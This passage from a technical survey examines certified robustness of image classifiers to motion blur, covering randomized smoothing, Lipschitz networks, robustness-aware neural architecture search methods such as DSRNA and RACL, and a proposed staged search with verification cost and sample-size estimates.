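TSS needs a *resolvable* transformation, which means that applying it twice must have the same effect as applying it once with some other parameter. The motion-blur family mixes the identity kernel with a full blur *P*, and combining two of its members gives

$$\big((1-z_1)\mathrm{Id} + z_1P\big) * \big((1-z_2)\mathrm{Id} + z_2P\big) = (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\,\mathrm{Id} + \big(z_1 + z_2 - 2z_1z_2\big)P + z_1z_2\,P*P$$

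Because of the last term, the result is not in the family. If *P* averages three pixels in a row, *P* ∗ *P* has the weights (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9 and covers five pixels, whereas every member of the family covers at most three. Motion blur is therefore not resolvable, and neither the blur certificate in TSS nor General Lipschitz applies to it directly. The same is true of box blur and sharpening.

A related family does compose. If *P*<sup>n</sup> stands for *n* blurs in succession, the kernels

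$$K_t = e^{-t}\sum_{n \ge 0} \frac{t^n}{n!}\,P^n$$

combine by adding their values of *t*, so the exponential calculation would work for them unchanged. They describe a different disturbance, however. At *t* = 1, about a quarter of the weight falls on pictures blurred two or more times. A certificate for these kernels wouldn't cover the original family.

TSS has a fallback for transformations that don't compose. It smooths with Gaussian noise on the pixels, which gives a certified L2 distance around any picture, and then checks enough transformed pictures that every other one lies within that distance of a checked one. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues needed elaborate bounds on the distances between transformed pictures. Motion blur is simpler because the blurred pictures lie on a straight line, so the distance between two of them is the difference in their blur strengths times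 ‖*r*‖.

The four strengths from the earlier example would also suffice here. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, a correct label in at least 85% of the votes certifies a distance of 0.26, just over the 0.25 required when ‖*r*‖ = 2. But Li and colleagues allow 10,000 votes for each checked picture, so the four checks take up to 40,000 runs, whereas a constant-1 network needs four. The risk of error also adds up over the four checks, to as much as 0.4%.

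None of these smoothing certificates depends on the base network's layers, so unstable ReLUs and loose bounds don't matter. A good base network reliably recognises randomly blurred or noisy pictures. It also needs to run quickly, because certification may multiply its running time by 100,000. One could look for a good architecture by training candidates on such pictures and comparing their accuracy, without a verifier.

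### Randomness inside the network

In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce HyCAS, a network that combines convolutions that have a Lipschitz constant of 1 with two random components. These are filters that project their input in random directions and noise in an attention mechanism. The whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2.

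Its certificates cover only L2 distances. Dhar and colleagues also report better resistance to L∞ attacks (independent noise on every pixel), but they show this by experiment, not proof. The largest gains over earlier defences were about 7.3 points in certified accuracy, on a set of chest X-rays, and about 3.1 points in accuracy under attack, on a set of skin-lesion images.

With *L* = 2 in the blur formula, a margin of 0.8 and ‖*r*‖ = 2 would certify strengths up to 0.14, half as much as for a constant-1 network. This comparison assumes equal margins, but a network with a larger constant can also produce larger ones. HyCAS is random, so its margin on a picture can vary from run to run, and one would have to estimate it by sampling.

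## Search methods and the robustness scores they optimise

People designed all the networks compared so far. *Neural architecture search* (NAS) automates the design by scoring many candidate architectures and returning the best ones. Several searches include robustness in the score, usually measured as accuracy under attack. A 2021 method instead measured robustness with a verifier's bounds, which makes it the closest known precedent for a search that targets certified robustness to blur.

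### Space, strategy and evaluation

A search needs a list of allowed architectures (the *search space*), a rule for choosing which to try next (the *search strategy*), and a way to score each one (the *evaluation*).

*Robust NAS under Adversarial Training* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the search space of an earlier benchmark, NAS-Bench-201, which is small enough to list completely. Every network in it stacks 15 copies of one small building block, a *cell*, and only the cell's design varies. A cell has four nodes joined by six edges, and each edge carries one of five operations: a 3 × 3 convolution, a 1 × 1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection, or "zero", which removes the edge. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many describe the same network, which leaves 6,466 distinct architectures.

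The simplest strategy is to try architectures at random. Local search changes one operation at a time and keeps changes that improve the score. Evolutionary search keeps a population of architectures and alters the best ones to produce the next generation. In reinforcement learning, a second program proposes architectures and receives the score as its reward.

Evaluating candidates usually takes most of the computation. *DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) lists two early searches, an evolutionary one that took 3,150 GPU days and a reinforcement-learning one that took 1,800. Later methods avoid training each candidate from scratch. Some train one large *supernet* that contains every candidate and let the candidates inherit its weights. Others train a predictor on the results of a few architectures, or use a proxy score that requires no training.

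### Searching by gradient

Differentiable search, introduced in 2018 by a method called DARTS, needs only a few GPU days or less. It puts all the candidate operations on every edge at once and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its own weight α:

$$y = \sum_{o} \alpha_o\, o(x), \qquad \alpha_o \ge 0$$

Gradient descent can now choose between operations by adjusting numbers. The program alternates between updating the network's ordinary weights *w* on one part of the training data and updating the operation weights α on another part. Using separate data prevents an operation from gaining weight merely by helping the network memorise pictures. At the end, the program keeps only the operation with the largest α on each edge and trains the resulting network from scratch.

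### Why a bound on the mixture has a gradient

A verifier's bounds fit into this scheme easily. Suppose that for every perturbed input *x*′, the output of operation *o* lies between *l*<sub>o</sub> and *u*<sub>o</sub>. Multiplying by the non-negative weights and adding gives

$$\sum_o \alpha_o\, l_o \;\le\; \sum_o \alpha_o\, o(x') \;\le\; \sum_o \alpha_o\, u_o$$

The interval bounds of the mixture are therefore the weighted sums of the operations' bounds, and the derivative of the lower bound with respect to α<sub>o</sub> is *l*<sub>o</sub>. Later layers transform these bounds with additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so the chain rule gives the derivative of the final margin bound with respect to every α in the network. Gradient descent can then shift weight towards the operations that raise that bound. The same holds for linear relaxation, where the weighted sum of the operations' lower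 lines is a lower line for the mixture. Linear relaxation also keeps any cancellation between the operations, which IBP loses, as it does for skip connections.

The bound holds for the mixture of operations, but the search keeps only one of them. Suppose the last edge before the final linear layer mixes operations A and B equally, and there are two rival classes. The lower bounds on the margins over these classes are −0.1 and 0.5 with A alone, and 0.5 and −0.1 with B alone. The mixture has margins of at least 0.2 over both, so the image is certified. Whichever operation the search keeps, one of the bounds is negative and the certificate is lost.

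Retraining would invalidate the certificate because it gives the network new weights. A bound computed during the search can therefore only help choose which architecture to train, and the finished network has to be verified from scratch.

### DSRNA and its two scores

Hosseini and colleagues presented this kind of search at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in 2021. Their method, DSRNA, adds a robustness score *R* to the DARTS objective:

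$$\min_\alpha \sum_{\text{validation}} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) - \gamma\, R\big(w^*(\alpha), \alpha\big)\Big], \qquad w^*(\alpha) = \operatorname*{argmin}_w \sum_{\text{training}} \mathcal{L}(w, \alpha)$$

Here γ is 0.01, and one gradient step replaces the full optimisation of *w*. The robustness score affects only the choice of operations. The ordinary weights are trained with the usual loss, so this is not certified training.

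One version, DSRNA-CB, obtains *R* from linear relaxation. It bounds each operation above and below with linear functions, multiplies these by the operation weights, and combines them across the network to get a lower bound on the output. The noise radius starts at 0.03 and changes during the search based on the gap between the computed bounds.

The published description leaves some doubt about how closely this score tracks certification. It defines the score as the lower bound on the network's output and does not mention subtracting a rival class's output, which a certificate requires. Its formulas also multiply a lower bound by the scale factor of batch normalisation, which is correct only when that factor is positive, because a negative factor turns a lower bound into an upper bound.

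The other version, DSRNA-Jacobian, uses slopes. The Jacobian *J* of a network at a picture lists how fast each output changes with each pixel. If *J*<sub>k</sub> is the row for output *k*, there are *K* outputs and *N* pictures, and the noise has length at most δ, the score is

$$R = -\frac{\delta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \|J_k(x_i)\|_q$$

The length ‖·‖<sub>q</sub> is the sum of the absolute slopes for independent pixel noise, and the ordinary L2 length for L2 noise. This score doesn't prove robustness, because it uses the slopes only at the unperturbed image. For example, a ReLU with input −0.1 has slope zero, but a small perturbation can make its input positive and its slope one.

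The candidate operations on each edge are two sizes of separable convolution (which filters each channel separately before mixing them), two sizes of a dilated version with gaps between the filter entries, max pooling, average pooling, a skip connection and a zero operation. The search trains a network of 8 cells with 16 initial channels for 50 epochs. Hosseini and colleagues then stack 20 copies of the best cell with 36 initial channels and train the resulting network for 600 epochs. On CIFAR-10, the search took 4 GPU days for DSRNA-CB and 0.4 for DSRNA-Jacobian on a single desktop graphics card.

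### What DSRNA achieved

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. SDARTS-ADV and PC-DARTS-ADV are differentiable searches that perturb the operation weights adversarially, and RobNet-large comes from a search based on attacks. The third column gives accuracy under 100-step PGD with noise of ±8/255. A certified radius is the largest noise for which the verifier could prove that the label does not change.

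| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Mean certified radius, pixel noise | Mean certified radius, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large | 78.57% | 49.24% | 0.0024 | 0.0167 |
| SDARTS-ADV | 97.39% | 56.77% | 0.0039 | 0.0337 |
| PC-DARTS-ADV | 97.51% | 56.83% | 0.0040 | 0.0336 |
| DSRNA-CB | 97.42% | 59.93% | 0.0049 | 0.0412 |
| DSRNA-Jacobian | 97.50% | 59.47% | 0.0048 | 0.0409 |

DSRNA-CB's certified radii on CIFAR-10 are about 22% larger than those of the best earlier search method. On MNIST, its radius for pixel noise is 11% larger, and its L2 radius is more than twice as large (0.429 compared with 0.177). The comparison with RobNet-large is less informative because that network was trained adversarially, whereas the others were trained with a Jacobian penalty.

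The DSRNA version that optimises a verifier's bound has radii only about 2% larger than the version that optimises slopes, and the optimisation took ten times the computation. The radii have no error estimates, so even that difference may not be real. DSRNA is therefore evidence that optimising some robustness score helps, but little evidence that the score needs to be certified.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that because their methods optimise these scores directly, they are "guaranteed to obtain robust architectures". The mixture example shows why that can't be right for certificates. The measured radii are better evidence, though they come from the same bounding method that DSRNA-CB optimised. An architecture could do well because this method bounds it tightly, and a complete verifier might rank the networks differently.

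Networks with the same mean radius can have different certified accuracies. A mean of 0.0049 could come from a proof at that radius for every picture, or from a radius of 0.0098 for half of them and zero for the rest.

DSRNA's clean accuracies are hard to reconcile with its accuracies under attack. Of the 6,466 architectures that Wu and colleagues trained adversarially, the most robust had 79.4% clean accuracy and 48.2% under PGD at the same noise level. DSRNA reports almost 12 points more under attack, with clean accuracy above 97% and no adversarial training. Perhaps the clean figures come from copies trained without the Jacobian penalty. Until someone reproduces both numbers on one trained network, they aren't evidence that a network can be robust without losing clean accuracy.

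The certified radii are small by current standards. A radius of 0.0049 is 1.25/255, while tuned certified training now certifies about 64% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. If a blur at full strength changes an image by an L2 distance of 2, it reaches DSRNA-CB's mean L2 radius at a strength of 0.02. The ImageNet experiments include no certificates, and DSRNA-CB's accuracy under PGD is slightly lower there than PC-DARTS-ADV's (45.39% against 46.59%).

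### Searching with Lipschitz bounds

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, apply the mixture argument to Lipschitz constants. If operation *o* has constant λ<sub>o</sub>, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lambda_{\text{edge}} \le \sum_o \alpha_o\, \lambda_o$$

and multiplying such bounds through the network limits its overall sensitivity. The zero operation has a constant of 0, so a search that minimised this bound alone would choose it everywhere and return a network whose output never changes. Their method, RACL, therefore minimises the classification loss subject to a limit on the bound. It draws the operation weights from probability distributions and requires the limit to hold with a set probability, 90% in the best configuration.

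This is not a certificate, even for the mixture, because the probability calculation replaces the true distribution of the bound with an approximation. The method also gives max pooling a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is too low when the windows overlap. With 3 × 3 windows and stride 1, brightening the brightest pixel changes nine outputs by the same amount, so the L2 length of the change triples.

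Dong and colleagues then retrain the chosen architecture without limiting its Lipschitz constant, whereas the orthogonal networks keep theirs at 1 throughout training. They report only accuracy under attack. With adversarial training, RACL reached 49.34% on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 20 steps, against 41.92% for PC-DARTS, the search it builds on. Without adversarial training, RACL scored 1.93% and PC-DARTS 0.18% under PGD with 10 steps, so the architecture provided little robustness on its own.

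### Searching with attacks

In *When NAS Meets Robustness*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020) looked for features that robust architectures share. They adversarially trained a supernet, sampled 1,000 architectures from it, trained each for three more epochs and measured its accuracy under attack. The mean was 50.3%, with a tail of much weaker architectures. Cells with more connections tended to be more robust. A linear rule based on which connections were present separated the best 300 architectures from the worst 300 with 98.7% accuracy, although leaving out the middle 400 made that task easier.

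The advice to use dense connections may be bad for certification. Every extra connection adds another branch to a sum, and interval bound propagation ignores any cancellation between branches. Each added convolution can also create more unstable ReLUs. A densely connected network could therefore resist attacks better than a sparser one and still receive fewer certificates, but Guo and colleagues did not run a verifier to check this.

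The data of Wu and colleagues suggest that the benefit of dense connections is small. The most robust architecture that uses all six edges has 48.3% accuracy under PGD at ±8/255. The best with two edges removed has 47.1%, and its clean accuracy is only a percentage point lower. With four edges removed, the best falls to 31.9%. Some connections can therefore be removed to make verification easier without losing much accuracy.

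*Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures* (Liu, Cheng and Jin, 2022) presents MORAS-SH, an evolutionary method that searches for architectures on a Pareto front instead of combining the objectives into one score. To estimate accuracy on clean and attacked images quickly, it gives each candidate the supernet's weights and tests it on part of the validation set. A predictor trained on results from the whole validation set provides an additional objective, which guides the search when the quick estimates are misleading.

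| Search | What it measures during the search | Robustness of the finished network |
|---|---|---|
| DSRNA-CB (Hosseini and colleagues) | linear bounds on the mixture | accuracy under attack and certified radii |
| DSRNA-Jacobian (Hosseini and colleagues) | slopes at clean pictures | accuracy under attack and certified radii |
| RACL (Dong and colleagues) | approximate Lipschitz bound | accuracy under attack |
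| RobNet (Guo and colleagues) | accuracy under attack, with inherited weights | accuracy under attack |
| MORAS-SH (Liu and colleagues) | clean and attacked accuracy, with inherited weights | accuracy under attack |

*NERO-Net* (2026) uses evolution to design convolutional networks that resist attacks. *HERCULES* (2026) compares searches for robust networks, with results given as accuracy under attack or under hardware noise. One of these searches, REASON, uses a measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack, but its ImageNet results are still accuracies under attack, including 18.27% under 100-step PGD. Another, UAE, uses reinforcement learning to choose a network together with the chip design that runs it. The resulting network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 80.64% to 78.39% under hardware noise. None of the searches described here includes blur in its score.

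### A benchmark of 6,466 trained architectures

It's hard to judge a search method without knowing how good the best available architecture is. Wu and colleagues measured this for the NAS-Bench-201 space by adversarially training every distinct architecture three times, from different random starts, on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a version of ImageNet reduced to 16 × 16 pixels and 120 classes. The roughly 58,000 training runs took about 107,000 GPU hours. Anyone can now test a search strategy in this space by looking up the results.

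The table shows CIFAR-10 results for several strategies. The random and local searches looked up 150 architectures per run, and their figures are averages over 100 runs.

| Strategy | Score it optimises | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, ±8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust architecture in the space | – | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| Local search | accuracy under PGD | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| Local search | clean accuracy | 79.6% | 47.8% |
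| Random search | accuracy under PGD | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| KNAS | training-free | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| NASWOT | training-free | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| AdvRush | differentiable, for robustness | 58.7% | 33.0% |
| DARTS | differentiable | 33.2% | 21.3% |

The differentiable methods did far worse than random choice, including AdvRush, which is designed to find robust architectures. DSRNA is also differentiable. It might avoid this failure because it used a different search space, but its published comparisons don't include random cells from that space.

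Clean accuracy guided the search almost as well as accuracy under attack. The two measures rank the architectures in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.985, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation. The rankings differ more among the best architectures, which matter most in a search, but local search using clean accuracy alone still found architectures only 0.3 points less robust.

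The training method changes the ranking much more. Jung's team had earlier attacked ordinarily trained networks from the same space. The rank correlation between accuracy under PGD in that dataset and in the adversarially trained one is only 0.38. A search among ordinarily trained networks therefore gives poor evidence about which one to train adversarially. The same could easily be true for certified training, which puts different demands on the weights again.

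### Training-free scores

KNAS and EigenNAS, a similar method in the benchmark, use a network's *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) to score it before training. For each pair of pictures, this kernel measures how much a weight change that affects the output on one also affects the output on the other. If many pictures are nearly identical under the kernel, it will be hard to train the network to tell them apart.

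Wu and colleagues extend the theory to adversarial training of very wide networks. Their bound on the error under attack depends on kernels computed from attacked images and from images attacked twice. In the benchmark, a score from the ordinary kernel has a rank correlation of 0.60 with accuracy under PGD at ±8/255. Using twice-attacked images raises the correlation to about 0.62.

Searches that relied on scores with correlations of around 0.6 did no better than random search. The correlation is measured over the whole search space, which contains many poor architectures, so a score can correlate well by recognising those even if it cannot distinguish the best architectures from the merely good ones. Papers that propose a training-free score for certified robustness should therefore report how good the selected architectures are, not only the overall correlation.

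### Attacked pictures and blurred pictures

Wu and colleagues also tested all the architectures on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption, including motion, out-of-focus, zoom and glass blur. At the highest severity, accuracy under PGD at ±8/255 had a rank correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on each of the four blurs. A search for high accuracy under PGD would therefore also have found architectures that do well on these blurs, at least within this search space and with adversarial training.

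Clean accuracy is almost as closely tied to accuracy under attack, so much of this agreement probably reflects how well each network classifies pictures in general. The agreement also concerns one fixed blur per picture, whereas a certificate covers every strength up to a limit. Nobody has computed certificates for these 6,466 architectures, so we don't know whether certified robustness would rank them the same way.

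For reduced contrast, the correlation between robustness to attacks and performance on the corrupted images was −0.57. This may not mean much, because the networks did badly on these images in general, but a search that scored architectures by their robustness to attacks would have favoured ones that did slightly worse on them.

### Hand-designed and searched networks

In *On Adversarial Robustness*, Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues compared searched networks with hand-designed ones, all without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the best searched network had 66% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, and the best hand-designed network had 54%. Under PGD, the hand-designed networks did better, with 20% to 26% accuracy compared with 3% to 11% for the searched ones. They conclude that hand-designed networks become the more robust choice as datasets grow and tasks get harder.

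The ImageNet results support this less clearly than the summary suggests. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores.

| Network | Design | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-169 | by hand | 61.9% | 10.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | by hand | 56.2% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50 | by hand | 46.3% | 4.7% |
| VGG-16 | by hand | 33.3% | 1.6% |
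| ProxylessNAS | by search | 59.6% | 6.5% |
| PC-DARTS | by search | 58.9% | 4.8% |

The hand-designed networks lead because of the DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 do worse than both searched networks shown. EfficientNet-B4, which scales up a searched network, scores highest of all under PGD, at 17.0%. The architecture family seems to matter more than whether a person or a program designed the network.

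Random cells from the DARTS search space had 14.5% accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10, twice that of the cell DARTS chose, though the results varied a lot between runs. Devaguptapu and colleagues infer that the space contains more robust architectures that the search fails to find. DARTS optimises clean accuracy, so its search does not favour them.

### How far an attack score can be trusted

The CIFAR-10 result has a more serious problem. Dong and colleagues also attacked networks without adversarial training, using the same ±8/255 noise and 10 PGD steps.

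| Network | PGD accuracy, Devaguptapu and colleagues | PGD accuracy, Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 24.27% | 0.00% |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.06% | 0.11% |
| DARTS | 7.09% | 0.12% |
| PC-DARTS | 9.84% | 0.18% |

The hand-designed networks lose their advantage in the second set of results. The two groups attacked different trained copies and used different step sizes, and either could explain part of the gap. An attack also gives only an upper limit on robustness, and a weak attack gives a high limit, so the 24% for ResNet-18 may mostly reflect how badly the attack worked on that network. A search that optimised such a score could select architectures on which its attack fails.

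A certified score, by contrast, underestimates robustness when its bounds are loose, so a search may select architectures that are easy to bound. This matters less when the aim is to obtain certificates, because the proofs are valid either way. For noise on 3,072 separate pixel values, the two scores are often far apart, and the true robustness lies somewhere between them. For blur with a single strength variable, a verifier that splits the range of strengths can close the gap completely, as Brückner and Lomuscio's did.

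## What a search for blur-certified networks would have to compute

No published architecture search has scored candidate networks by their certified robustness to blur, so the procedure proposed here is untested. It draws on results from certified training, verification and architecture searches that use adversarial attacks.

### The objective

Training turns an architecture *a*, a choice of training settings *h* and a random seed *r* into a network with weights θ. A verifier *V* with a fixed time limit then tries to certify each image against every kernel in a stated family 𝒦. The search has to solve

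$$\max_{a,\,h}\; \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Cert}_V(a,\theta;\mathcal{K})\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathrm{Clean}(a,\theta)\big] \ge c$$

where Cert<sub>V</sub> is certified accuracy, Clean is clean accuracy, *c* is the lowest clean accuracy the user will accept, and 𝔼<sub>r</sub> is the average over seeds.

Certified accuracy already counts errors on clean images, so a network that assigns every image to the same class gains little. The floor *c* instead rules out a network that gives up ten points of clean accuracy for one more point of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues set similar floors in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, limiting their CIFAR-10 search at ±2/255 to networks with at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy. Repeating the search with several floors would trace a trade-off curve between clean and certified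 accuracy.

A network's score also depends on how the search combines results across kernels. For the six perturbations that Brückner and Lomuscio tested on ResNet18, at four kernel sizes and strengths up to 0.4, the average certified fraction is 88%. If an image counts only when it is certified for all 24 combinations of perturbation and kernel size, the fraction is at most 82%, because only 41 of the 50 images are certified against vertical motion blur at sizes 7 and 9. With an average, strong results on horizontal blur could offset weak results on vertical blur. Requiring all 24 certificates prevents this, so it seems the better choice for a camera that can shake in any direction.

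### Architecture, training and verifier

Training settings can change the score as much as layers do. According to Müller and colleagues, two benchmarks from the 2022 verification competition use the same residual architecture and differ only in the strength of the attack used in adversarial training. A comparison of architectures needs to vary the architecture and give each one the same tuning effort.

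To see what the verifier contributes, let *R* be the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every kernel in the family, and *U*<sub>V</sub> the share for which this is true but the verifier can't prove it. Then

$$\mathrm{Cert}_V = R - U_V$$

Suppose network A has *R* = 70% and *U*<sub>V</sub> = 20%, while network B has *R* = 60% and *U*<sub>V</sub> = 5%. The search picks B because *R* − *U*<sub>V</sub> is 55% for B and 50% for A, even though A is more robust. B is the right choice for someone who needs proofs from this verifier, but a stronger verifier could reverse the ranking.

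Training can be designed to lower *U*<sub>V</sub>. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) encourages stable ReLUs during training so that an exact verifier finishes sooner. The paper also shows how to detect the problem by comparing the certified score with two upper limits: accuracy under a 40-step attack, and the share of images left after the verifier has found its own counterexamples. In the example, a good attack would lower B's upper limit to about 60% but A's only to 70%.

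*U*<sub>V</sub> should be close to zero for a one-variable blur and a splitting verifier, as it was in the ResNet18 tests. The distortion becomes serious when kernels have many free entries, or when the search scores networks with a single pass of bounds to save time.

### The cost of verifying every candidate

Brückner and Lomuscio run 6,000 queries for ResNet18, one for each of 50 images under each of 120 settings (four kernel sizes, five strengths and six perturbations). Their time column has no unit, but the entries are probably totals in seconds over the 50 images, since they go up to 14,980 and each query is limited to 1,800 seconds.

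In their runs of the neighbourhood method, a single timeout adds about 7,200 to the total, or two hours in seconds, so those runs probably had a longer limit than the 1,800 seconds used elsewhere. If the limit was the same, the column may count something else, such as the combined time of four processes, and the estimates below would be four times too high.

If the ResNet18 column is in seconds, it adds up to 1,092,456 seconds, or about 303 hours. The table scales this total to 100 candidates and gives the same kind of estimate for two smaller benchmarks, with 50 images and 120 settings per candidate in every case.

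| Benchmark | Average time per query | One candidate | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| oval21 (small convolutional networks) | 1.8 s | 3 hours | 12 days |
| sri_resnet_a (small residual network) | 3.4 s | 6 hours | 24 days |
| resnet18 | 182 s | 303 hours | 3.5 years |

These times are from one 28-core server, and a verifier that runs on graphics cards could be much faster. But each answer for ResNet18 took about a hundred times as long as for the small convolutional networks, so a first search should probably use small networks.

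Some of the 120 settings are also redundant. A certificate up to strength 0.6 also covers 0.2 and 0.4, and a counterexample at 0.4 rules out certificates up to 0.4 or any higher strength. Binary search therefore needs at most three queries per kernel instead of five. A verifier that started at *z* = 0 and worked upwards could return the largest certified strength directly. Each kernel size would still need its own proof.

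An IBP pass takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, so one pass for each of the 6,000 queries equals 12,000 runs, slightly more than classifying the CIFAR-10 test set once. This takes seconds on a graphics card. The saving is so large that any practical search will use a score that is quick to compute somewhere, and its success will then depend on whether that score ranks the candidates correctly.

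### Screening all candidates

A staged search spends little on most candidates and a lot on a few. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

| Stage | Candidates | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 100 | inherited from a supernet | one bound pass per kernel, plus tests at eleven strengths |
| Short training | 20 | from a shortened certified training run | the same, on more images |
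| Full training | 5 | from tuned training with several seeds | complete verification |

Screening untrained networks would be a mistake, because it would discard wide networks that do well after training. Weights inherited from a supernet are better, provided that the supernet is trained on blurred images and bounds, but they are still only a rough guide. Liu and colleagues note that such weights may not be reliable for judging candidates, and that other researchers have fine-tuned them for a few steps first.

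IBP may certify no images for any candidate at this stage, in which case the number of certificates can't be used to rank them. The average lower bound on the margin still can, but it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the last layer's weights and offsets doubles every margin and every bound without changing any predictions. Dividing the bound by the margin on the sharp image removes this effect. Splitting the range of *z* into ten pieces would tighten the bounds and require ten times as much computation, starting from a very small amount.

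Another score that takes little compute is the share of images that a candidate classifies correctly at every one of eleven blur strengths. This share is an upper limit on certified accuracy. For one-variable blur, it may well rank candidates better than the bound does, since a complete verifier can certify nearly every image on which a network is truly robust. The bound is still useful for predicting how long verification will take. A candidate that ranks very differently on the two scores should go forward to the next stage, because it may be a robust network with loose bounds.

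### Does the cheap score rank trained networks correctly?

Before the search, one should pick perhaps 30 architectures at random, train and verify them fully, and compare their final ranking with the ranking from the low-compute score.

Kaulen and colleagues did something similar for pixel noise, comparing certified accuracy from CROWN's single pass with certified accuracy from complete verification. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 over twelve combinations of dataset, noise level and training method. It was between 0.84 and 1 for CIFAR-10 at ±8/255, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at ±2/255.

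The low value comes from a case where splitting adds many certificates that the single pass misses. One-variable blur is likely to be such a case too, so a high correlation for large noise is weak evidence that the correlation would be high for blur. The samples were also small, with ten networks for the MTL-IBP figure and two for one of the perfect correlations. All the networks were on a Pareto front for the single-pass score, so the correlations don't measure how well that score separates good networks from bad ones.

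With thirty networks, a measured correlation of 0.76 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.55 to 0.9. Thirty would still be enough to detect a score as misleading as accuracy under attack after ordinary training was in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues.

Besides the correlation, we need to know whether the best of the 30 would have survived the screening. A simple safeguard during the search itself is to fill five of the 20 second-stage places at random. If the random five do as well as the chosen fifteen, the screening isn't helping.

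### Short training for some

Some evidence suggests that short or simplified training can guide a search. *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, 2023) found that the quality reached by adversarial training with little compute correlates highly with the quality reached when more compute is used. Using the low-compute results as estimates made tuning up to 2.1 times as efficient. The study covered training settings and attacks, not architectures and certificates, so the second stage needs its own ranking check.

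Certified training also can't be shortened by simply stopping it early. In Kaulen and colleagues' tuned MTL-IBP settings for ±2/255, the ramp-up to full-size perturbations takes 74 to 83 of the 160 epochs, so a run stopped after 40 epochs would have trained only on perturbations well below full size. With blur, the network would have learned to withstand faint blur, and the search might pick a different architecture than it would at full strength. A shortened run should therefore compress the whole schedule, so that it still reaches full blur strength and trains there for a while.

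Shrinking the network is riskier than shortening the training schedule. Liu and colleagues report that architectures chosen by training smaller versions on smaller tasks may not perform well on the real task. Smaller datasets look safer, at least for attacks, since the architectures in Wu and colleagues' benchmark ranked similarly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and reduced ImageNet. MNIST would still be a poor choice for blur, because its digits lack the fine texture that blur removes from photographs.

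The search also doesn't have to verify every candidate on the same number of images. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2024), in *Accelerating Adversarially Robust Model Selection for Deep Neural Networks via Racing*, pick the most robust network from a given set by racing, which means dropping networks once the evidence puts them clearly behind. This was 108 times faster than verifying every network on the whole test set when choosing among 31 MNIST networks, and 42 times faster for 27 CIFAR-10 networks. Part of the speedup comes from finding vulnerabilities with few images. Images chosen to expose vulnerabilities can rank networks well, but they would give a misleading estimate of certified accuracy, so the finalists' certified accuracy needs to be measured on randomly chosen images.

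### Full verification for a few

By this stage, tuning can take as much computing time as verification. Kaulen and colleagues' searches for good MTL-IBP settings at ±2/255 took 114 hours for CNN5, 237 for CNN7 and 409 for the wide CNN7, each on one H100 graphics card. At CNN7's rate, tuning all 100 candidates would take about 23,700 hours, while tuning five would take about 1,200.

A bug in a verifier could decide which network wins, and a search would tend to find such a bug because it favours whatever scores highest. Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, so a second verifier can check the certificates of the search's top networks. One of the tools, ACT, also checks sampled runs of the network against the computed bounds, because a value outside its bounds reveals an error in the verifier. For blur, this means running the network at random blur strengths and checking that every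 neuron stays within its bounds.

Counterexamples also need checking. Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule, under which a submitted input must satisfy the specification exactly and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001 earns points but can't be used to prove another tool wrong. A blur counterexample is a single value of *z*, so anyone can check it by blurring the image by that amount and seeing which label the network gives.

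The results should list certified, refuted and undecided images separately. If a finalist has many undecided images, a longer time limit may change its rank, and trying one takes less computation than another round of search.

### How many images

With *n* randomly chosen images and a true certified fraction *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At *p* = 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points with 50 images and about 2.5 with 1,000. ResNet18's 80% against full sharpening of size 9 could therefore easily be 70% or 90% on a larger sample. Testing 120 settings doesn't reduce this error much, because they all use the same 50 images, and if those images happen to be easy, the results will be too high for every setting.

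Using the same images for every candidate makes comparisons more precise, because an unusually hard image then counts against all of them. Suppose two networks have similar scores and disagree on 10% of 1,000 images. The margin of error for the difference is then about 2 points, compared with 3.5 points if each network had its own set of 1,000 images and *p* = 80%. The competition's benchmarks don't ensure that networks share images. For the residual networks, Müller and colleagues describe drawing images at random and rejecting any that the network misclassifies, so two networks can end up with different images.

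Verifying 1,000 images is feasible for small networks. With 24 kernels and at most three queries for each, an image takes up to 72 queries, so the set takes up to about 69 hours per network at sri_resnet_a's average speed. At ResNet18's speed it would take up to 3,640 hours, so a search over networks of that size would have to use fewer kernels or a much faster verifier.

### Why the winner's score is too high

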